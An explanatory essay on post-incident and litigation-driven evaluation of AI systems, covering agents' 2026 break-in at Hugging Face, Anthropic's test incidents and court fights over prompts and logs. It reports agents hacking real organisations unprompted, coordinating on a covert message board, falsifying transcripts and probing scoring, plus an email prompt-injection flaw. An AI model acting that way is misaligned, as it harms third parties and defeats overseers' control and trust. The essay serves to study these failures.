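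## What changes when the evaluation follows an incident?

Unlike a scheduled review, a post-incident investigation starts from a known failure, which makes some questions much easier to answer and others harder.

After the health chatbot's user is hospitalized in August, nobody has to ask whether the chatbot can give dangerous advice. The company's engineers know which conversation to read and have an urgent reason to do so. They may also get records that are normally private, such as the hospital's notes.

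Evaluators following up on an incident pick the conversation because it ended badly, so it can't show how often the chatbot fails. Suppose they ask the chatbot the same question 100 times and get a dangerous dose 60 times. If only one user in 10,000 words the question that way, the failure affects about 6 users in 100,000, and a headline about a 60 percent failure rate would be very misleading.

Knowing the outcome can also suggest a false cause. If the bad conversation came a day after a software update, the engineers may blame the update. But if the company updates the chatbot every other day, about half of its harmless conversations also happen a day after an update. The engineers need a sample of ordinary conversations for comparison to learn whether updates matter.

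Investigators also work under time pressure, because users, journalists and lawyers want an answer within days. The company may switch off the faulty system to protect people, which is sensible but can leave the investigators with nothing to test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 happened during internal testing. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an unreleased research model. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards that its public products use so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

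The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps without supervision. Some first reached the internet on 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

The incident is strong evidence that these models can attack a real company without being asked to. It is much weaker evidence about how often customers' agents would do so, because those agents run with safeguards and are rarely told to hack anything. OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

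### Three accounts of the same event

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and Redwood Research each produced an account of the incident. Hugging Face, the victim, had some reason to show that it had responded well but little reason to protect OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the main figure from Hugging Face's forensic analysis, roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

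OpenAI had the most information and the most to lose. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. On 26 August, METR published the third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Account | Interest in the result | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Victim, with its own security to defend | Traces of the attack on its systems | The models' reasoning |
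| OpenAI | Developer, open to blame and possible claims | Its own systems, models and staff | OpenAI decided what to publish |
| METR and Redwood Research | No fee, but a wish for future access | Agents' transcripts and messages, supplied by OpenAI | The main model, and anything outside the agreed scope |

These accounts are not three independent pieces of evidence. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's data, and OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, so a mistake in the data could affect both. Hugging Face's records are more useful as a check. For example, OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to 13 July, and Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day. The agents' transcripts also show them losing access then.

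Comparing the accounts can also correct errors in them. The Decoder reported that the models wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the models' reasoning, concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face could see what the attackers took but not why they took it.

Some of the most damaging facts come from OpenAI itself. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A company has little reason to invent warnings it missed, so these admissions are credible even though no outsider has confirmed them. OpenAI's claim about the guardrails on its public products deserves more caution, because it reassures customers. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI's filters for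 hacking would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their scope.

### Seven questions

On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
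5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the seventh evaluation. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The team also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour.

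The seventh question is fair. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. But the question draws attention to a test rather than to OpenAI's own methods, which the omitted question about training would have addressed.

The team also could not calculate how much an impossible task raised the chance of misbehaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 came to exchange messages on an improvised message board. The transcripts covered only agents that had used the board, so the team had none from agents that had impossible tasks but never used it.

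OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Those dates left out the use of similar message boards in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

### Two days that became six

OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators wrote a report and raised questions about how OpenAI had built its datasets, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August. This time it used a simple search to supply 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. After removing the overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

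How OpenAI selected the transcripts affected what the team could learn from them. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. The team could not have estimated that share from the first batch, because agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to show signs of it. The larger batch also helped the team correct a misreading. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to an agent that had organised much of the activity.

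To check whether the new data was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. However, many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

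The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August, so the credits are unlikely to have swayed its verdict in OpenAI's favour. But the team depended on OpenAI's models, because three people could not have read this much material in six days without them. OpenAI also controlled how fast the team could use the models, and raised the limit tenfold over the three visits.

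The most serious gap was that Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what the model had done but could not rerun it with a detail of the situation changed to see whether it would do the same again.

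### Using one suspect to read the evidence

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the team could check. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

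Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The team worried that such summaries made the agents look more honest than they were. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected them.

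In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says the researchers don't believe the model deceived them but have no way to confirm that it didn't. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

This matters most for reassuring findings. In a short post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, a finding that rests partly on an automated search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable reader would find widespread deception 80 percent of the time if it existed and would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if it didn't. If that reader found none, the odds of widespread deception would fall by a factor of nearly 5. A reader that tended to excuse the agents might have the same false alarm rate but find widespread deception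 only 40 percent of the time, so finding none would cut the odds by a factor of only about 1.6.

A model that excuses the agents is unlikely to report misconduct that didn't happen, so this bias affects alarming findings less. But the team warned that the model might have erred in the other direction, by exaggerating how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

Using one or more models from other companies might have reduced the overlap between the model under investigation and the model used to read the transcripts. But it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, unless the investigators ran a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's premises.

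### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although it agreed at the start that the team could describe the scope and terms of the work. The team's private report to the company quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations, so the team paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

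OpenAI's comments led the team to make corrections and to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they were conscious that if they made the experience too unpleasant, AI companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They write that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

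Given this admission, the report's wording is likely to be milder than it would be if the evaluator did not need access again. Any criticism that stayed in was probably hard to leave out.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents within a day. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open in the test environment, which an outside partner ran.

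The earliest of the three dated from April. The records had existed for about three months, but nobody found the problem until an incident involving a rival gave Anthropic a reason to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

On 9 September Anthropic announced a fourth incident, from January. The company's first review had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents had missed a set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside investigation revealed a gap in the company's own search before the investigators had reported anything.

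Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so they were an easier test than unknown incidents would be.

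The three original incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. That figure doesn't show how often the models misbehave when they have the chance, because the internet may have been open in only a small share of the runs. If it was open in 600, for example, the rate in those runs would be 1 in 100.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5. The exercises were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the institute's denominator includes only runs in which the model could reach the internet.

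The institute ran that test, so it was investigating an event that its own decision had contributed to. It no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. It published an independent report on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's assessment, so readers can compare the tester's account with the developer's.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company concluded that they believed it. It also drew some optimism from its most recent model, which had stopped when it realised its target was real.

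By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their own statements, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly.

Much of the new evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw, and watched what it did. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers restarted the recent model that had stopped the attack by itself, it carried on in most of the new attempts, so its good behaviour in July's account may have been luck. METR and Redwood Research could not run such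 experiments on OpenAI's research model.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to say what they would do in a real environment.

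Anthropic's revised account is less flattering to the company than its first, which makes it more believable. But Anthropic still chose the experiments and judged their severity, and it has so far examined the fourth incident only briefly. An outside team could check this work.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of 5 December 2026. The Indian Express notes that METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving is a separate project.

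### What investigators need

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for such investigations. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR wants investigators to establish what happened, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work.

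METR accepted that all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could supply basic facts sooner. The table compares the access METR asked for with what OpenAI gave and what Anthropic has announced.

| METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, not the main model | Under discussion in July |
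| Full transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees, who may share confidential information |
| Search the training data | No, because training was out of scope | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days | Eight weeks, with the option to extend |

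Investigators can use only what the company has kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the information investigators need into three groups. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of each part of the system, including the model's reasoning and the time of each step. System documentation and access cover the system's exact version and settings, a log of changes and, if necessary, the model itself. Tool information shows which outside services the agent could use, what it tried to do with them and what errors came back.

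Ezell and colleagues link these records to possible causes. Suppose the health chatbot looked up the dose on a website that gave the wrong figure. From the model's answer alone, the error would look like a gap in the model's knowledge. Investigators would need a record of the web page to see where the figure came from. If the page gave the right dose and the model misread it, the same record would point them to the model.

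A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how little the public record can reveal. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to disclose private information. The public notices described what happened, but outsiders needed the logs and the model's reasoning to work out why the assistant had obeyed and whether Microsoft's fix was sufficient.

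Even OpenAI could not supply everything on the list. The transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team built a method to estimate the missing action times and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

A company that keeps records for a limited time may delete them before anyone knows they matter. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' conversations for 30 days by default. If the injured user complained six weeks after the bad advice, the conversation would already be gone under that default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, extending it when an investigation becomes necessary, and keeping logs longer where mistakes could be severe, such as when an agent handles someone's money. Longer storage reduces users' privacy, so they propose that published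 incident reports contain redacted logs and that only investigators see the full ones.

### Company-set scope and the charge of public relations

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the records, withheld the main model and could edit the result. A critic might reasonably say that the company got credit for an independent investigation while avoiding the questions that could have hurt it most.

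Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI was forthcoming within the agreed scope. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions while its own investigation was under way, and twice invited them back when they said the data was inadequate. They think bringing in outsiders early is very valuable and call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They also published the exercise's limits in detail, which they would have had little reason to do if it were public relations.

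The reply is convincing about the seven questions, because the findings were unflattering to OpenAI and the team tested the data's completeness for itself. It doesn't apply to the questions that the agreement left out. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the investigation is no evidence that either was adequate, even if OpenAI cites it that way. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's technical report before its publication and did not check its claims.

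Companies also decide which incidents to disclose, and even an excellent investigation of a disclosed incident provides no evidence about the undisclosed ones. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters story on Anthropic, adds that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

In aviation, the law addresses these problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides what to investigate, without needing an airline's invitation, and writes the report itself. Its investigators can enter a crash site, inspect records and subpoena evidence, and the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the board takes charge of them.

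Manufacturers still take part, because they understand their own machines best. The NTSB admits them as "parties" that supply experts and help to gather facts, but it does the analysis without them. It can also expel them, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published investigative information without approval. Tesla said it had withdrawn. RAND researchers have criticised the system because the parties have a stake in the outcome, so legal powers don't remove every conflict of interest.

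With similar powers, investigators of the Hugging Face incident could have examined events going back to May, looked into why staff let the test continue after the June alert, and collected evidence from Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. They could also have demanded access to the research model, which OpenAI says it encrypted rather than deleted. They would still have had more than a thousand enormous transcripts to read, and might have needed AI to read them.

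The main drawback of an NTSB-style investigation is that it is slow. The NTSB usually takes a year or two to finish a major one, whereas by September Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with its successor. The board partly solves this by publishing a preliminary report of the basic facts, usually within about a month. The six-day investigation at OpenAI resembles a preliminary report and appeared about as quickly, but no outside body is required to write the full report.

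## What changes when the evaluation is commissioned for a dispute?

In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to hand over evidence to outsiders. METR and Redwood Research had no such legal backing at OpenAI. But the people who collect that evidence work for one side, and that side's lawyers decide how much of it anyone else sees.

In the health chatbot case, the injured user's lawyers would probably start by hiring a consultant to advise them privately. The consultant asks the publicly available chatbot a few thousand questions and tells the lawyers which kinds produced dangerous answers. If the results look promising, the lawyers hire an expert to testify. In American federal courts, a testifying expert must give the other side a report that includes the data behind it, but a consultant's work normally stays private. The lawyers can therefore steer the expert towards the kinds of question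 that produced dangerous answers. Even if the expert discloses every run they did and testifies honestly, the jury will see a sample that someone picked after looking at the answers. The company's lawyers can do the same with questions the chatbot answered safely.

### The New York Times and the missing attempts

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, its complaint included more than a hundred examples of models reproducing its articles. Many were in an exhibit of passages that GPT-4 had repeated word for word. An exhibit like this raises the question of how hard someone had to try to get the model to produce the text, just as an exhibit of dangerous medical advice would.

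*OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes OpenAI's allegation that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". According to OpenAI, the hired tester needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the model to reproduce Times articles, exploited a bug with deceptive prompts, and had to give the model portions of those articles.

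In its *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024), The New York Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that it had to do this only because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A model that had never seen an article would not continue it accurately for several paragraphs, so one such output is strong evidence that the model memorised the text, whether it took one attempt or fifty thousand. But the complaint also said the model needed only "minimal prompting", and the newspaper argued that ChatGPT could draw readers away from its website. The number of attempts matters a lot to those claims, for the same reason that one alarming answer in 5,000 tries is weak evidence of a chatbot's failure rate.

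Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit* describes the 2024 hearing on OpenAI's request that the court make the Times hand over its failed attempts. The newspaper's lawyer said the Times would not rely on that work because the case was about how an average user uses ChatGPT, and that failed attempts would not disprove copying during training. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused OpenAI's request at the hearing. OpenAI was still pursuing the prompts in March 2026, when it also asked to question the newspaper's consultant under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

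The newspaper's position is reasonable as long as it never asks the court to infer from the exhibit how often ChatGPT copies articles. But that limit applies only in court, and someone who saw the examples in the news could easily conclude that ChatGPT copies articles all the time.

### Two rulings on unused prompts

Another lawsuit against OpenAI, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, produced a written ruling on the same question. A group of authors attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint as evidence that ChatGPT had been trained on the books. OpenAI wanted all their tests, including those in which ChatGPT had failed to summarise a book, and the account settings they had used. The authors offered only the full exchanges that led to the examples in the complaint.

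The work-product rule protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. Opponents can sometimes get factual material if they have a substantial need for it and no reasonable substitute. Opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking, gets almost complete protection.

In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce everything. As quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024), he considered failed tests and account settings closer to bare facts than to legal thinking. He also held that the authors had given up any protection by including selected results in the complaint. They had argued that OpenAI could question ChatGPT itself, but he replied that OpenAI could not replicate their tests without the settings and the exact wording of the prompts.

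District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned the order in August. According to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024), she held that the prompts were opinion work product because lawyers had written them and they showed how the lawyers thought ChatGPT should be questioned. OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them, so the lawyers did not have to disclose their unused prompts or the answers.

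*The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) reports that in 2025 another judge in the same California district followed *Tremblay* in a case against Anthropic. It also describes *United States v. Heppner*, a New York ruling from February 2026 in which a judge refused to protect documents that a defendant had made with an AI tool on his own initiative and later sent to his lawyer. So if the injured user, without a lawyer's instructions, had spent September trying to make the health chatbot repeat its mistake, the company might be able to demand the whole record, but it probably could not if a lawyer had typed the same questions.

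Illman's order would have made the evidence easier to evaluate. The arguments for Martínez-Olguín's ruling are that lawyers would test less if they had to give every disappointing result to their opponents, and that OpenAI could easily run its own tests on its own model. The second argument is weaker when the company is the one that ran the tests. Its lawyers can use the same protection to hide tests in which the health chatbot gave dangerous advice, and the injured user may be unable to repeat them because the company has replaced the model.

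### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen and colleagues describe a catch-22 in lawsuits over AI. A claimant must show a court that access to the company's system is necessary, but often can't show this without information that only access would provide. The company doesn't have to grant access until the claimant has shown it is necessary. Cen and colleagues call this "proof privatization" and identify seven sources of asymmetry between the two sides. The table applies them to the health chatbot.

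| Source of asymmetry | What the company has and the injured user lacks |
|---|---|
| Model | The version that gave the advice in August |
| Data | The medical text and human feedback used in training |
| Documentation | The engineers' reasons for setting the safety filter where they did |
| Logs from use | The 200,000 spring conversations and the 40 alerts |
| Expertise | Staff who know how the system works |
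| Compute | Enough computing power to run a million test questions |
| Infrastructure | Software that runs, records and grades the tests |

Lawyers mostly argue about access to the model and the data, but the last three rows can matter just as much. In the Times case, OpenAI gave the news organisations two virtual machines to search its training data. The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when results on one of the machines disappeared. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had requested the change that caused the loss, that it affected only a temporary drive, and that the newspaper just needed to run its searches again. Even on OpenAI's account, the publishers were doing difficult technical work on equipment that OpenAI controlled.

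Choosing an expert can be difficult because so many AI specialists work for AI companies. OpenAI tried to stop the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an expert for the newspapers suing it, from seeing its confidential documents because he worked for another AI company. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the objection because OpenAI had not shown that his employer was a meaningful competitor.

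Companies also argue that the AI system didn't make the disputed decision. Families of elderly patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it cut off necessary treatment because of a program that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth said the program only guided its doctors. The families' contract claims survived because the insurer's policies had promised that doctors would make such decisions. A patient whose policy contained no such promise might have had a much harder time bringing a similar claim.

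Claimants in an injury case can sometimes obtain evidence that the company says it doesn't have. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Florida, killing a young woman and seriously injuring her companion. Tesla said it did not have some of the crash data, but a specialist hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. In 2025 a jury found the company partly responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. Although the data emerged through a lawsuit and the plaintiffs paid to recover it, the car recorded it before anyone had a motive to shape it, so it has the advantages of an operating record.

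### Two courts and the same DNA software

In the two TrueAllele rulings, much depended on whether the claimant could find a way around the catch-22. In *Chubbs*, the defence submitted a statement showing a good general understanding of how the DNA program worked, and the California court reasoned that this undercut the defence's claim to need the source code. The court also accepted the existing validation studies and expert testimony, most of which came from the program's developer, Mark Perlin, a witness for the prosecution.

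In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court called it circular to use the developer's evidence to refuse the defence the access it needed to challenge that evidence. The court noted that Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, had written six of the seven studies. It also had an example of what a source-code review can find. Experts who read the code of FST, another DNA program with a similar approach, found that it left out some of the less informative genetic data, which could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. The published descriptions of FST's method had not revealed this. The court ordered access to TrueAllele's code.

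The defence in *Pickett* could cite FST only because a federal judge in New York had ordered the release of that program's code in another case in 2016. A defendant seeking the first such order has no earlier case to cite.

There is a fair argument for the *Chubbs* approach, since the best test of a DNA program is to run it on samples with known answers, and a program with ugly code can still be accurate. But if the developer always chooses the samples, errors on the kinds of sample he left out will go unnoticed. Someone reading the code could find an error like the one in FST without guessing which sample would expose it.

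Courts have mostly followed *Chubbs*. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order its release in 21. Different legal standards don't explain the pattern, since *Chubbs* and *Pickett* applied similar versions of the same standard.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for future disputes. The judge would first ask whether the claimant can't prove the case with the access they already have but could prove it with the company's access. The next step compares two ratios:

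requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

The baseline is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the legal claim. Benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and risk is the company's expected loss from granting it. Suppose the baseline for the injured user is permission to question the August version of the chatbot, with a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $20,000, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 10. A request for anonymised logs, with a benefit of $600,000 and a risk of $50,000, passes because its ratio is 12. A request for a complete copy of the model, with a benefit of $50 million and a risk of $20 million, fails because its ratio is 2.5. In the last step, the company may offer a substitute that would serve the claimant equally well.

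The idea that one kind of access can replace another is useful because it gives judges options between full access and none. The ratios would be harder to use, because nobody knows the dollar value of a company's risk from releasing logs, and each side would hire another expert to estimate it.

### When a company can keep its own report secret

Work-product protection usually lets a company withhold a report that it commissioned because of litigation, but not one that it would have commissioned anyway.

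The leading example is a 2020 ruling about a data breach at the bank Capital One. In July 2019 the bank learned that a hacker had taken the personal data of about 100 million Americans. It hired a law firm, and within days the firm, the bank and the security company Mandiant signed an agreement for Mandiant to investigate the breach and report to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for the report, Capital One said it was work product.

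The court asked whether Capital One had commissioned the report because of the expected litigation, and whether it would have commissioned a substantially similar report without it. The bank clearly expected lawsuits. But it had hired Mandiant before the breach to respond to incidents of this kind, and the new agreement covered much the same services, with the lawyers now in charge. The bank first classified Mandiant's fee as a business expense, and it shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. In May 2020 a magistrate judge concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons and ordered it to hand the report over. A district judge upheld the order the next month.

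The retailer Target offers a comparison. After hackers stole customers' card details in 2013, it set up an ordinary investigation of the breach and a separate one to help its lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015 a court let Target keep most of the lawyers' investigation private, partly because the plaintiffs could get the facts from the ordinary one.

The report's purpose also decided *Palmer v. Hoffman*, in which a railroad wanted the court to treat its accident report as an ordinary business record. If a company tries to keep a report secret by saying it was written for litigation and later publishes it, the earlier claim weakens the main reason to trust the report.

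The Capital One ruling discourages companies from making wide use of reports on their own security failures, even though such use is desirable. The bank lost partly because it had used its report widely. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues interviewed people who handle data breaches and found that lawyers often restricted who could read an investigator's findings. Some told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. If companies treated AI incidents the same way, the engineers who could fix the health chatbot might never learn exactly why it failed.

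### Red-teaming under lawyers' direction

Some law firms now offer AI red-teaming, often with data scientists on staff. In a typical arrangement, a company asks its lawyers whether its chatbot could expose it to claims for injury or discrimination. The lawyers hire the testers, and the contract says the tests are meant to help the lawyers give legal advice. The testers report only to the lawyers, who pass on their conclusions to a small group at the company. Engineers carry out routine testing separately and keep their own records.

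These tests usually happen before anything has gone wrong, so the company may not be able to say that it expected a particular lawsuit. It therefore relies mainly on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice and can cover specialists whom a lawyer needs to give that advice. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so although the user's lawyers can't demand the red team's report, they can ask an engineer under oath whether the chatbot has ever recommended a double dose. They can also test the chatbot themselves if they can get access.

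A company has a weak claim to secrecy, as Capital One did, if it would have done the same red-teaming without its lawyers. The claim is even weaker if a law or contract requires the tests. But lawyers have good reasons to be involved in some technical projects. A witness for OpenAI testified that members of its legal team worked on an internal project to stop its models from repeating their training text, as one would expect for a project about copyright.

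A privileged test makes users safer if it leads to a repair, but it gives outsiders no evidence. Defenders of privileged testing usually argue, plausibly, that companies look harder for problems when they don't have to hand the results to an opponent. If a company later publishes a favourable result from such a test, readers should discount it heavily, as they would any other selected result. Courts partly address this problem, because a party that uses part of a privileged report to support its case may have to disclose the rest, but no comparable rule applies to press releases.

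### Tests that both sides can check

Evidence from a dispute is strongest when each side can examine the other's data. The Times case is an example. OpenAI says the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, but the argument later centred on a de-identified sample of 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

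The whole sample was much better evidence than OpenAI's selection would have been, because both sides had access to the same conversations. If OpenAI had written the search, its opponents could not have known what the search missed. The table gives the main results from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which presents them as evidence that OpenAI's models rarely repeat articles. The publishers would no doubt describe some of these results differently.

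| Test | Expert for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million user conversations | OpenAI | 24 word-for-word repetitions, or 0.00012% |
| Analysis of user conversations | The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | OpenAI | None in more than 68,000 answers |
| More than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles | OpenAI | On average, 2.3% of an article's text |
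| More than 250 million prompts, using nonpublic models and special settings | The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Some text from under 2.6% of articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The agreement between the first two rows is more convincing than either result alone, because the publishers' experts had a strong incentive to find more repetitions than OpenAI's expert but found almost the same rate. Both results could still share an error, because a search for exact repetition misses close paraphrases, which the Times also complains about.

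At a rate of 1.2 per million, a service that handled a billion conversations a day would repeat an article about 1,200 times a day. That may be trivial in a copyright case, but it would be serious if each response recommended a dangerous dose.

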